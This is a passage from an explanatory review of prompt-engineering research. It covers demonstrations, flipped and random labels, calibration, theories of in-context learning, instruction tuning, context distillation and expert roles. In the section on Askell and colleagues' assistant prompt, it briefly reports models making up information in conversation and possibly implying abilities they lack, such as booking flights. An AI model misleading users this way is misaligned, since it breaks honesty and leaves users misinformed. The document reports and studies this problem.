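The GPT-3 results suggested that better models would benefit more from demonstrations. Later tests have had mixed results. Rudyk, Oertel and Hebig (2026), in *Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions*, compared older and newer models from three families on writing Python functions. Each few-shot prompt included two example inputs with the outputs the function should return. These examples partly specify the function, whereas an ordinary demonstration would show a different problem with its solution. They ran each model three times on the 195 functions that remained after exclusions. The table gives averages calculated from their counts.

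| Model | Solved without examples | Solved with two examples | Gain (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 81.7 | 90.0 | +4.3 |
| GPT-4o | 82.7 | 85.0 | +1.2 |
| Qwen2 7B | 72.0 | 68.0 | −2.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 72.7 | 74.3 | +0.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 67.7 | 75.0 | +3.8 |
| Mistral Large | 79.3 | 88.7 | +4.8 |

Rudyk and colleagues conclude that newer GPT models gain less from such additions because they have absorbed much of what the prompts used to supply, while Qwen models "continue to benefit substantially". The counts support a weaker claim about Qwen, since the examples made the older model worse and the newer one solved fewer than two extra functions out of 195. Whether newer GPT models gain less is also uncertain. Khojah and colleagues, whose 2025 study this one partly repeats, had also tested GPT-4o, and their few-shot prompts raised its score on the same 195 functions from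 47.7% to 51.6%. That gain of 3.9 points is close to GPT-3.5's gain in Rudyk and colleagues' study.

The company DeepSeek went further in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), its report on the reasoning model R1. It stated that few-shot prompting "consistently degrades" R1's performance and advised users to describe the problem and the output format without giving examples. The report gives no figures for this comparison and doesn't name the tasks. DeepSeek itself used three demonstrations when it tested R1 on DROP, a reading test that involves arithmetic, and reported an F1 score of 92.2.

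Demonstrations helped R1 on at least one task, so the word "consistently" is too strong. *Explainable Sentiment Analysis with DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports a test in which R1 sorted Amazon reviews into five levels, from very negative to very positive. Its accuracy was 76.77% with no demonstrations and 91.29% with 30. The line between neighbouring levels is a convention that R1 cannot work out by reasoning, but labelled reviews show where it lies. A math problem has no such convention, so demonstrations may help less there.

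Demonstrations that show only answers can still help the models of late 2026, at least when those models have little room to reason. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) describes a test with networks of fruit names, in which the model must name the fruit two steps to the right of a given one. The researchers tested three commercial models, with reasoning effort set to "low" for Gemini-3.8-Flash and "none" for the other two, and limited responses to 16 tokens. All three improved substantially with demonstrations, and GPT-6.1-Terra exceeded 80% accuracy with 32 of them. Learning to rule out certain fruits could explain some of the gain but not all of it, because the results were clearly different when the researchers shuffled the information about the network.

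## What demonstrations tell the model: the task, the format or the answer rule

GPT-3's developers did not settle whether their model learned tasks from demonstrations or recognized tasks it already knew. Later researchers studied this mostly with classification, in which a model chooses one of a few labels. In SST-2, for example, it labels sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. A model could use solved examples to work out which sentences get which label. Or it could learn much less from them, such as that it should judge sentiment, which it already learned to do in training, and answer with one of two words.

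To separate these possibilities, researchers change the labels in the demonstrations but still mark the model's answers against the true labels. With two equally common labels, guessing scores 50%, and the two hypotheses lead to these predictions:

| Labels in the demonstrations | If the model learns the rule from them | If they only point to a known task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random | Accuracy falls towards 50% | Accuracy hardly changes |
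| Flipped ("positive" for "negative" and the reverse) | Accuracy falls far below 50% | Accuracy hardly changes |
| Meaningless ("foo" for "negative", "bar" for "positive") | Accuracy hardly changes | Accuracy falls towards 50% |

A model could also do some of both, and then its results would lie between the two columns.

### Locating a task

Reynolds and McDonell (2021), in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, argued that demonstrations mainly locate a task among those a model has already learned. Their evidence was a test of French-to-English translation on two of the smaller GPT-3 models. They compared prompts in the style of the GPT-3 paper with a plainer prompt, which put "French:" before the French sentence and "English:" after it. These are the BLEU scores of the larger model:

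| Prompt | No demonstration | One | Ten |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Style of the GPT-3 paper | 18.7 | 24.1 | 27.9 |
| "French:" and "English:" | 33.3 | 27.6 | 33.4 |

Ten demonstrations added 9.2 points to the original prompt's score and almost nothing to the plain prompt's. A single demonstration lowered the plain prompt's score, and Reynolds and McDonell found that GPT-3 had processed the example and the new sentence as parts of one continuous text.

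This is only one test, and translation suits their argument well, since a model must learn to translate during training. On the smaller model, the plain prompt without demonstrations scored 23.5, slightly less than the original prompt with ten demonstrations (25.1). Limits on OpenAI's service kept Reynolds and McDonell from trying to reproduce the 38.3 that GPT-3's developers had reported with 64 demonstrations. Better wording can replace some demonstrations, but this test doesn't show whether that holds when a model could learn the rule from the examples.

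### Random labels

If demonstrations only locate a task, their labels need not be correct. Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* with six language models of 774 million to 175 billion parameters. They used each model with a direct method, which chooses the most probable label given the input, and a channel method, which chooses the label that makes the input most probable. Each prompt contained 16 demonstrations, with either correct labels or labels drawn at random from the task's label set. The tests covered 26 datasets, but the two largest models ran on only six.

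Random labels lowered the scores of nearly all models by 0 to 5 points. The average loss was 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple-choice tests, and demonstrations with random labels usually still worked better than no demonstrations. Min and colleagues also tried demonstrations in which every label was wrong. With these, GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, kept 97% of the gain from demonstrations on multiple-choice tests, but its classification score fell by almost 10 points.

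Min and colleagues then altered other parts of the demonstrations. Replacing the inputs with sentences from unrelated text usually lowered scores by 3 to 16 points. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered scores by 5 to 16 points with the direct method, but by at most 2 with the channel method, in which the model doesn't have to produce the label. Demonstrations that contained only inputs or only labels were about as bad as no demonstrations, or worse. They concluded that demonstrations help mainly by showing the possible labels, the kind of text to expect and the layout.

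These averages hide some large differences. On a test of sentiment in financial texts, random labels lowered GPT-J's score by nearly 14 points. Several models scored little better than guessing on many classification datasets even with correct labels, so random labels couldn't lower those scores much.

Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, repeated the test with newer models and disagreed with Min and colleagues. Besides accuracy, they measured log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label. If this probability falls from 0.9 to 0.6, the model still chooses the correct label and its accuracy stays the same, but the log-likelihood falls by 0.41, from −0.105 to −0.511. They found an average drop of the same size for the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 model on SST-2. The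 largest LLaMA-2 model, with 70 billion parameters, did worse with random labels on all nine datasets, though by only 0.04 on a test of whether two sentences mean the same thing.

Kossen and colleagues suggested several reasons for the disagreement. Min and colleagues had not measured probabilities, and they had used at most 16 demonstrations, although random labels do more harm as a prompt gets longer. Only one of the models Min and colleagues tested had more than 20 billion parameters, and larger models react more strongly to random labels. Some of the tasks were too hard for the models.

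Kossen and colleagues also tested whether models could identify which of two of the researchers had written a private message, a new task that no model could have seen in training. The LLaMA-2 models did better than guessing and improved with more demonstrations. They may already have been able to tell authors apart in general, but they could only have learned how these two people write from the prompt.

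### Flipped and meaningless labels

Unlike random labels, flipped labels contain a rule the model can learn, and that rule contradicts its training. In *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently*, Wei and colleagues (2023) put 16 demonstrations of each label in the prompt and flipped a growing share of the labels. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 averaged 90.3% accuracy with correct labels and 22.5% with all of them flipped, so it mostly followed the flipped labels. Google's PaLM models fell as low as 31%. The original GPT-3 models fell only to about 50%, and the accuracy of small models often hardly changed.

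Small models lost much more accuracy than large ones when the labels were "foo" and "bar". In one task, deciding whether one text follows from another, PaLM models with 8 billion and 62 billion parameters performed at chance, while the 540-billion-parameter model did well above it. Under the predictions above, this means that the large models learned the rule, while the small ones relied mostly on their earlier training.

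Wei and colleagues attribute this difference to size, but training evidently matters too. The largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters, behaved like a small one. The accuracy of Flan-PaLM, the instruction-tuned version of PaLM, never fell clearly below 50% with flipped labels, even at 540 billion parameters. But with meaningless labels, the 8-billion-parameter Flan-PaLM beat PaLM of the same size by 9.6 points. Instruction tuning therefore made PaLM better at learning a new rule but less likely to apply one that contradicts the usual meaning of the labels. This may not be true of instruction tuning in general, because text-davinci-002 is also instruction-tuned and followed the flipped labels.

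In the models Kossen and colleagues tested, performance stopped improving after a certain number of demonstrations when the labels contradicted what the model had learned in training. Additional instructions helped somewhat, but none they tried made the models follow the new rule fully.

### How much of a demonstration is needed

Alfageeh and colleagues deleted parts of a demonstration instead of replacing them. They used delta debugging, which programmers use to find the smallest input that still triggers a bug. A program cuts the example into segments and tries the prompt with some of them missing. If the model still produces the same logical formulas for two test requests, the program keeps the deletion. It then tries smaller segments and stops when it can't remove anything more.

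The full example had 1,749 characters. At temperature 0, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters needed only 223, and Mistral Small with 24 billion needed 1,077. Identifiers such as "P1" and "C1", which mark the slots in the output, survived more often than most other parts. The program removed 72.6% of the text that explained how one request related to the previous one. Alfageeh and colleagues concluded that the models depend more on the example's pattern than on its content, which fits what Min and colleagues found about layout.

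However, their test was biased toward this conclusion, because the task consists largely of writing output in an unusual format and the program judged every deletion by the same two requests. The shortened prompts also didn't always work on other models. When the researchers tried each model's shortened prompt on the other five models at temperature 0, they got usable output in 22 of 30 cases. The prompt from the 32-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 failed on all five.

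### Order and calibration

Demonstrations can also influence answers in unintended ways. Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, gave a GPT-3 model with 2.7 billion parameters four solved examples from SST-2. Changing only their order could move accuracy from 54.3%, close to guessing, to 93.4%. In another test, a negative example followed by a positive one gave 88.5% accuracy, and the reverse order gave 51.3%.

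Zhao and colleagues traced these swings to three biases. The model favours labels that are frequent in the prompt, labels near the end of the prompt, and words common in the training text. When three positive examples were followed by a negative one, it answered "Negative" nearly 90% of the time. On a test with 14 equally common topics, GPT-3 chose "book" 11 times as often as "artist".

Such biases shift the probabilities for all inputs in the same direction. The model may still give "Positive" a higher probability for positive reviews than for negative ones, but 50% is no longer the right threshold for separating them. With one prompt, raising the threshold to 68% gave 94% accuracy.

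Calibration corrects for the shift without labelled data. The idea is to give the model the same prompt with an empty input, such as "N/A", and see which label it prefers when there is nothing to judge. The general formula is

q = softmax(Wp + b)

where p is the list of label probabilities for the real input and q the corrected list. The softmax function turns any list of numbers into probabilities without changing their order. Zhao and colleagues set b to zero and made W a diagonal matrix that divides each label's probability by its probability for the empty input. The method therefore chooses the label with the largest value of

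P(label | demonstrations, real input) / P(label | demonstrations, "N/A")

In one of their prompts, the demonstrations were "Subpar acting.", labelled negative, and "Beautiful film.", labelled positive. GPT-3 then gave "N/A" a 61.8% probability of being positive. Suppose that a new review gets 58%:

| | Positive | Negative |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probability for "N/A" | 0.618 | 0.382 |
| Probability for the new review (invented) | 0.58 | 0.42 |
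| New review divided by "N/A" | 0.94 | 1.10 |

Calibration changes the answer from "Positive" to "Negative", because the review made the model less inclined to answer "Positive" than it was with no review. GPT-3's developers used a similar ratio, but this one keeps the demonstrations in the second prompt, so it also corrects for biases that the demonstrations cause.

On AG News, a test of sorting news stories by topic, calibration raised the largest GPT-3 model's average accuracy with four demonstrations from 61.0% to 85.9%. The standard deviation across different sets of demonstrations fell from 10.9 points to 1.3. Calibration did little on other tests, such as RTE, a test of whether one text implies another, where the same model gained 1.7 points with four demonstrations.

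Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) found in *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them* that calibration raised a GPT-2 model's accuracy, but accuracy still varied widely with the order of the demonstrations. They also tested all 24 orders of four demonstrations on models of different sizes and found none that worked well across models. One order scored 88.7% with the largest GPT-2 model and 51.6% with the next largest.

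Bad orders of the demonstrations usually made a model give the same label to almost every input. Lu and colleagues used this to find better orders without more labelled examples. They had the model write sample inputs, then label them using each order. They scored each order by the entropy of the labels, −Σ p log p, where p is the share of sample inputs that received a given label. A 50–50 split between two labels has an entropy of 0.69, and a 90–10 split has 0.33. Choosing orders with high entropy raised the largest GPT-2 model's accuracy on SST-2 from 66.8% to 81.8%.

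### Format, and whether the sensitivity persists

Even punctuation can change the results. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) varied separators, spacing, capital letters and the numbering of options, but kept the demonstrations and their order fixed. They compared ten formats for each of 53 tasks. The median gap between the best and worst format was 7.5 points, and the largest reported gap was 76 points, with the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 model. Larger models, more demonstrations and instruction tuning did not eliminate the gaps.

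Prompt format can change which model scores higher. Sclar and colleagues compared two LLaMA-2 models, with 13 billion and 70 billion parameters. In about 14% of the cases where one model beat the other by at least 2 points, a different format put the other model ahead by at least 2 points.

Models from 2024 and 2025 are still sensitive to the order of demonstrations, although they seem less so than earlier models. In *Order Matters*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models with ten sets of demonstrations, each in ten orders. The standard deviation of accuracy averaged 2.0 points across orders and 2.3 across sets. Lu and colleagues had found 10.7 points across orders for the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 model on SST-2, though the tasks and methods differ. For GPT-5 nano, the only commercial model Li and colleagues tested, order mattered slightly more than the choice of examples (2.3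 points against 2.0).

Some of the apparent sensitivity to format comes from the way researchers score answers. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) gave the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model multiple-choice science questions in 12 differently worded templates. The standard deviation of accuracy across templates was 28 points when they scored the model by the probabilities it gave the options, but 0.5 points when another language model judged whether its written answers were right. They didn't vary the order of demonstrations, so their result doesn't account for the findings about order. *Format Sensitivity Index* (2026) also attributes much of the variation in four instruction-tuned models to answers that the scoring program could not read.

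Demonstrations can reduce a model's sensitivity to the wording of a prompt. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) reports that for most models, the first demonstration reduces it more than later ones do. In *Many-Shot CoT-ICL*, Chung, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested prompts with up to 128 demonstrations. The order of the demonstrations mattered little in classification, but when they contained written reasoning, order mattered more as their number grew.

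### In-context learning as Bayesian inference

Theories of in-context learning have to account for both the task location and the rule learning in these experiments. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, start from the fact that every document in the training text has some hidden property, which they call a concept, that influences what comes next. A biography, for example, often gives a name and then a nationality. To predict text well, a model has to infer the concept from what it has read so far. It can do the same with demonstrations. If there is a finite number of concepts, the formula is

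P(output | prompt) = Σ P(output | concept, prompt) × P(concept | prompt)

where the sum runs over all concepts. Xie and colleagues use the prompt "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", "Marie Curie was". In a simplified version with invented numbers, there are two concepts, texts about nationalities and texts about occupations, with prior probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8. After a name, the correct nationality has a probability of 0.5 in the first kind of text and 0.05 in the second. Each demonstration therefore multiplies the odds of the nationality concept by 10.

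| Demonstrations | P(nationality concept) | P(occupation concept) | P("Polish") |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.14 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.29 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 0.96 | 0.04 | 0.48 |

In the last row, for example, P("Polish") is 0.96 × 0.5 + 0.04 × 0.05. The demonstrations make the right concept more probable, which raises the probability of the right answer even though they never mention Marie Curie or Poland.

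Xie and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, this process selects the right concept as the number of demonstrations grows. They write the weight of a wrong concept θ, relative to the right one, as exp(n × r(θ)), where n is the number of demonstrations and r(θ) is the average log ratio of the probability of a demonstration under the wrong concept to its probability under the right one. In the example, r is log(0.05/0.5), or −2.30, so the factor is 0.1 after one demonstration and 0.01 after two. The proof assumes that the model has learned the distribution of its training text perfectly and that this text includes the concept behind the prompt. It also assumes that the concepts differ enough to outweigh the oddity of the prompt, since ordinary documents don't jump from Einstein to Gandhi.

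This theory can explain why random labels do little harm. A film review followed by the wrong sentiment label is far more typical of a sentiment task than of most other texts, so it still makes the sentiment concept more probable. Flipped labels would change the answers only if the model also had a concept of reversed sentiment. The theory doesn't predict which models have this concept, so it is compatible with the results for both large and small models.

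Other findings fit the theory of Xie and colleagues less well. Kossen and colleagues found that models give more weight to demonstrations near the question. If demonstrations were independent pieces of evidence about a single concept, their position would not matter. Xie and colleagues also trained small networks on artificial text and found that larger networks learned better in context even when they predicted the training text equally well. Their theory can't explain this difference because it concerns only the distribution of the training text.

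### Induction heads and gradient descent

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), by Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic, offers another account, based on attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. An induction head continues repeated patterns. If the current token is A and an earlier A was followed by B, the head makes B more probable as the next token. The researchers found that models became much better at using earlier text at the point in training when these heads formed. Disabling the heads in small models reduced this ability, but the evidence for large models was mostly correlational.

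Induction heads would explain why models copy the layout of demonstrations and repeat their answers too often. In a test of factual recall by Zhao and colleagues, 50.2% of GPT-3's answers repeated one of the four answers in the demonstrations, when only 24.7% should have. But exact copying can't label a review the model hasn't seen, so Olsson and colleagues suggested that some heads match similar text as well as identical text. Such a head could learn "foo" and "bar" by copying the label of the most similar review. It would copy random labels just as readily, yet random labels did little harm in many of Min and colleagues' tests. Similarity can also be a poor guide in harder tasks. When Chung and colleagues chose demonstrations for geometry problems, the most similar problems gave worse results than the least similar ones, probably because problems that look alike can need different methods.

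The gradient-descent account compares in-context learning to fine-tuning. Gradient descent is the usual way of training a network, and it changes the weights in small steps that reduce the error. As Wei and colleagues note, several papers from 2022 and 2023 showed that transformers, the type of network behind these language models, can carry out such learning procedures internally in simple settings. Suppose the demonstrations are the number pairs 1 → 2 and 2 → 4, and the rule to learn has the form y = wx. With w starting at 0 and a step size of 0.2, one step of gradient descent on the squared error gives

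w = 0.2 × (1 × 2 + 2 × 4) = 2

so the prediction for x = 3 is 6. A simplified attention layer can get the same result without changing its weights. It multiplies the new input by each earlier input, uses the products to weight the earlier outputs, and adds them up: 0.2 × (3 × 1 × 2 + 3 × 2 × 4) = 6.

This account explains how a model could learn a rule that was not in its training text, such as how to tell two people's messages apart. Kossen and colleagues object that the arguments for it are largely theoretical, with little solid evidence from large language models. The account also has difficulty explaining why the order of examples matters. The sum in the example is the same whichever pair comes first, but reversing two film reviews lowered a GPT-3 model's accuracy from 88.5% to 51.3%.

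## Instructions and expert roles

An instruction describes the output the user wants, while a demonstration is an example of that output. Here is an invented task, rewriting a date, written both ways. The correct answer is "2021-05-09".

```
Instruction:     Write the date as year, month, day, with dashes in between.
                 9 May 2021 =

Demonstration:   3 March 1998 = 1998-03-03
                 9 May 2021 =
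```

The instruction fixes the order of the parts, but a model could still write the month as "5" or "May". The demonstration shows that months and days have two digits. But its day and month are both 3, so it doesn't show which comes first, and "2021-09-05" would also fit. If the prompt contains both the instruction and the demonstration, only the right answer fits.

If D is the instruction, the production sequence is

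Q → D Q ⇝ D Q A

An instruction needs no solved examples and takes up little of the context window. In Reynolds and McDonell's translation test, two plain labels improved the larger model's translations more than ten demonstrations in another format did. That result does not show whether models respond to an instruction's meaning or just to suitable words.

### Misleading and irrelevant instructions

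If a model responds to the meaning of an instruction, a wrong instruction should lower its accuracy. Webson and Pavlick (2021) tested this in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, mainly on RTE, a task where the model judges whether one text implies another. They wrote more than 30 prompt templates of five types.

| Type of template | Example of the text added to the premise and hypothesis |
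| --- | --- |
| Instructive | "Are we justified in saying that" |
| Moderately misleading | "Can that be paraphrased as" |
| Extremely misleading | "is this a sports news?" |
| Irrelevant | A remark about boiling bonito flakes for too long |
| Null | Nothing |

Webson and Pavlick tested ALBERT (235 million parameters), T5 in three sizes (up to 11 billion), and GPT-3 (175 billion). They also tested T0, an instruction-tuned version of T5, and T0++, which was trained on more datasets. Neither had been trained on this kind of task. GPT-3 received 16 demonstrations in its prompt, but the other models were fine-tuned on 4 to 256 examples, each written into the template. Most of the results therefore concern how quickly a model learns from examples during fine-tuning.

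Irrelevant templates worked about as well as instructive ones in these tests, for every model and any number of examples. Misleading templates lowered performance somewhat, but without a clear pattern. T0 did worse with the extremely misleading templates, while ALBERT did worse with the moderately misleading ones. For GPT-3, only the null templates were significantly worse than the instructive ones.

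The choice of answer words mattered much more. With 32 examples, ALBERT's median accuracy was 22.2 points higher when "yes" meant that the premise implied the hypothesis than when "no" did. The 3-billion-parameter T0 learned faster when it was asked whether the paragraph started with "the" and had to answer "yes" or "no" than when it was given a proper instruction and had to answer "cat" or "dog".

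In the tests without any examples, which are closest to ordinary prompting, only the T0 models scored clearly above chance, and only T0++ did significantly better with instructive templates than with each of the other types. But even T0++ scored 78% when the template asked whether the text was grammatically correct, the same as with one of the proper instructions. All the texts were grammatical, so a model that answered the question as written would have scored 52.7%.

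Webson and Pavlick concluded that there was little evidence that models understand instructions as people do. They had assumed, without testing, that people would do badly with irrelevant instructions. Webson, Loo and colleagues (2023) compared people with models in *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?*. Each participant saw a single test item, followed by four control items, and answered "Yes" or "No". For the misleading instructions, the researchers picked sentence pairs for which the stated task and the inference task had opposite answers, so each answer showed which task the person or model had done.

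People given irrelevant instructions did the inference task by default, as the models did. When the text between the sentences was a complaint about English inflections, people scored 79%, T0++ and Flan-T5 (another instruction-tuned T5) 83%, GPT-4 75% and GPT-3.5 67%. A good score with irrelevant text is therefore poor evidence that a model misunderstands instructions.

When the instructions were misleading, people generally did the task the instructions described, while T0++, Flan-T5 and, to a lesser extent, GPT-3.5 tended to do the inference task anyway. GPT-4 behaved more like people, but not consistently. When asked whether two sentences had the same meaning, it gave the answer to the inference task for every item. The original finding applies to the early instruction-tuned models and only partly to GPT-4. Webson and colleagues could not tell which part of GPT-4's training made the difference,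 because OpenAI had published little about it.

In *Did You Read the Instructions?*, Yin, Vig and colleagues (2023) deleted parts of the task definitions given to models to see which parts matter. Performance dropped substantially only when they removed the description of the output, especially the list of labels. An automatic method could delete 60% of the tokens with no loss of performance. The importance of labels is consistent with the large effect of answer words in Webson and Pavlick's tests, and with Min and colleagues' finding that demonstrations help partly by showing the possible labels.

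### Training models to follow instructions

Base models often do poorly on a request given without examples. Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) suggested in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* that this is partly because such prompts don't look like the models' training text. They used instruction tuning to address the problem and called the resulting model FLAN.

"Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners" used a base model of 137 billion parameters and 62 existing datasets, sorted into 12 clusters by type of task. Each dataset had ten templates, such as "Please translate this sentence to French". Up to three reversed the task, for example by requesting a film review instead of a judgment about one. The model trained on the datasets' inputs and correct outputs, with a randomly chosen template for each example.

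To find out whether this helped with new kinds of task, the researchers left out a whole cluster, trained a model on the others and tested it on the missing one. They repeated this for each cluster they tested. When testing on inference, they also left paraphrase datasets out of the training, because the two tasks are similar.

Without demonstrations, FLAN did better than its base model on most datasets. With the best template for each dataset, it also beat GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets when GPT-3 had no demonstrations, and on 10 when GPT-3 had them. The comparison with the base model is the better measure of instruction tuning, since GPT-3 differs from FLAN in other ways. Instruction tuning helped little on tasks that already consisted of finishing a sentence or paragraph. FLAN beat its base model on only three of seven such tasks.

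To test whether the gain came from the instructions or just from practice on many tasks, the researchers fine-tuned one model on bare inputs and outputs, and another with only the name of the task and dataset in front of each input. Both did substantially worse than FLAN on new tasks.

Instruction tuning also lowered performance on new tasks for models with 8 billion parameters or fewer. The researchers suggested that learning the training tasks might use up a small model's capacity. This can't be a general limit, because in Webson and Pavlick's tests the 3-billion-parameter T0 scored above chance on inference without examples, while T5 models without instruction tuning barely did.

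FLAN learned from datasets with fixed answers. For InstructGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used prompts that people had submitted to earlier versions of the model (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). Human labellers compared the models' outputs, and the researchers used these preferences as the reward signal to fine-tune GPT-3, which made the kinds of output people preferred more probable. This works for requests with no single correct answer, such as writing a story. The labellers found InstructGPT's outputs more appropriate than GPT-3's, and InstructGPT followed explicit constraints in instructions more reliably.

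Such training leaves the zero-shot production sequence unchanged. It changes only the sampled production, so that suitable answers have a high probability without added text.

### A prompt for better conduct

A prompt can also affect how a model behaves towards its users. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) wanted a model that was helpful, honest and harmless. They defined a helpful model as one that makes a clear attempt at the task and asks for missing details, an honest model as one that gives accurate information and expresses the right amount of uncertainty, and a harmless model as one that avoids offensive language and refuses to assist with dangerous acts.

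The researchers put 14 invented conversations, about 4,600 words in total, before each user's request. In each one, a polite assistant gave helpful and accurate answers. This method is few-shot prompting, except that the examples demonstrate a manner of answering instead of a single task. Two of the researchers wrote the conversations without much planning, before the tests existed. None of the conversations showed the assistant refusing a harmful request.

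The researchers tested models of 13 million to 52 billion parameters on about 200 pairs of responses that they had written themselves. The model had to give the better response a higher score, where the score was

log [P(response | request) / P(response)]

GPT-3's developers used the same kind of correction for common phrases. The prompt improved accuracy, and more so in larger models. It also helped on the items about harm, although the conversations contained no examples of refusal.

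In this test, models only had to choose the better of two responses, which is easier than writing one. They scored highest on honesty even though they made up information in actual conversations. Askell and colleagues also feared that a prompt might only produce an imitation of an honest assistant. For instance, a model might imply that it can book a flight because the assistants in its training text could.

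The prompt also reduced toxic language. The researchers had the models continue 500 toxic and 500 non-toxic openings and scored the results with an automatic detector. Without the prompt, larger models wrote more toxic text. The prompt lowered toxicity for both kinds of opening, and for the toxic ones it did so more in larger models. However, automatic detectors make mistakes, and other methods designed to reduce toxicity have lowered it further.

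On two programming tests, the prompt made small models worse but improved those with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters. It slightly lowered scores on LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict a passage's last word. People who chatted with the models slightly preferred the full prompt to a version with only one conversation. They didn't try a model with no prompt, because it would probably not have kept to the format of a conversation.

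### Training the effect of a prompt into the weights

The 14 conversations filled more than half of the models' context window of 8,192 tokens. Fine-tuning on the conversations would avoid this, but its effect differs from that of prompting. Askell and colleagues give the example of a list of the numbers from 1 to 63. A model with this list in its prompt will almost certainly continue with 64. Fine-tuning a model on the list makes it more likely to produce such lists, but gives it no particular tendency to begin its next text with 64.

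They therefore developed context distillation, which trains a model to respond without the prompt as it would have responded with it. It works as follows:

1. The original model reads a piece of ordinary text with the prompt C in front and computes the probabilities of the next token.
2. A copy of the model reads the same text without C and computes its own probabilities.
3. Training adjusts the copy's weights to bring its probabilities closer to the original model's.

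For text x and possible next tokens y, the difference to reduce is

Σ P₀(y | C, x) × log [P₀(y | C, x) / P(y | x)]

where P₀ is the original model, P is the copy and the sum runs over all tokens. This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero only when the two sets of probabilities are the same. Suppose there are two possible tokens, and the original model with the prompt gives them 0.8 and 0.2. If the copy gives each 0.5, the divergence is 0.8 × log(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × log(0.2/0.5), or about 0.19. If training moves the copy to 0.7 and 0.3, it falls to about 0.03.

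In production notation, Q → C Q ⇝ C Q A becomes Q ⇝ Q A. The prompt is no longer needed because its effect is now in the weights. On many tests the distilled models did about as well as the prompted ones, and they reduced toxicity by a similar amount. People preferred the prompted model to the distilled one about 53% of the time, so some of the effect may have been lost.

### ExpertPrompting

Askell and colleagues used the same assistant for every request. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *ExpertPrompting*, instead had the model invent a different expert for each one. Their method has five steps:

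1. The researchers prepare three sample requests, each with a description of an expert suited to answer it. They do this only once.
2. A program puts these samples, with a general instruction to describe the most suitable agent, before the new request. The model writes a description of an expert.
3. The program drops the samples and puts the new description before the request.
4. The model answers.
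5. The program deletes any opening in which the model introduces itself as the expert.

If S stands for the general instruction and the three samples, and E for the new description, the production sequence for steps 2 to 4 is

Q → S Q ⇝ S Q E → E Q ⇝ E Q A

ExpertPrompting calls the model twice, so the designer can't know in advance exactly what text will precede the question. The second plain arrow also deletes S and moves E to the front, whereas few-shot prompting only adds text. Sumers and colleagues cite ExpertPrompting among early methods that pre-process the input. They describe using the model itself for pre-processing as a later development, but ExpertPrompting already does this.

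In one example, GPT-3.5 was asked to describe the structure of an atom. It first wrote a long description of a physicist who could explain protons, neutrons and electrons, the nucleus, the electron shells and the forces between particles. Its answer then covered the electromagnetic and strong nuclear forces, which its answer without the description had left out. The description gave the model both a role and a list of things to mention, and the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

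Xu and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer 52,000 requests. For a random sample of 500, they asked GPT-4 to compare the answers written with and without the expert description, shuffling the order of the two answers to avoid favouring one position. GPT-4 preferred the answer written with the description 48.5% of the time and the ordinary answer 23% of the time.

This result is limited because GPT-4 rated the answers without correct ones to check them against, and models used as judges can favour longer answers. Answers averaged 108 words with the ordinary prompt, 109 with a fixed sentence telling the model to imagine it was an expert, and 138 with a description of an expert. Xu and colleagues took the greater length as a possible sign of thoroughness, but it could also have raised the ratings by itself.

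They also fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on the expert answers. As with context distillation, the aim was to keep the effect of the added text without including it in each prompt. They estimated that the resulting model had about 96% of ChatGPT's capability, again with GPT-4 as judge and on only 80 questions, and acknowledged that this figure needed more rigorous validation.

### Expert roles and correct answers

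Tests on questions with known answers have found little benefit from expert roles. *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?* (2024) reports that ExpertPrompting raised accuracy on reasoning benchmarks by 1% on average, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.21). This is consistent with GPT-4's preference for the expert answers, since a judge can prefer a longer or more professional answer that is no more likely to be correct.

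Zheng, Pei and colleagues (2023) ran a much larger test with shorter roles in *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*. They combined 2,410 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects, with 162 roles, from "lawyer" and "software engineer" to "mother" and "friend". The prompts took forms such as "You are a lawyer" or "You are talking to a lawyer". They tested instruction-tuned models from four families, with 3 billion to 72 billion parameters. Across the models, none of the roles significantly improved accuracy over a prompt without a role. Most had no significant effect, and some lowered accuracy.

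Roles that matched the subject of the question did only about 0.4 points better than roles that did not. Choosing the best role for each question after the fact raised accuracy a great deal, because at least one role often led to the right answer. But with 162 attempts, this would happen even if roles changed answers at random. Zheng and colleagues also trained classifiers to choose a role in advance, but the results were little better than with a random role, and for one model they were worse.

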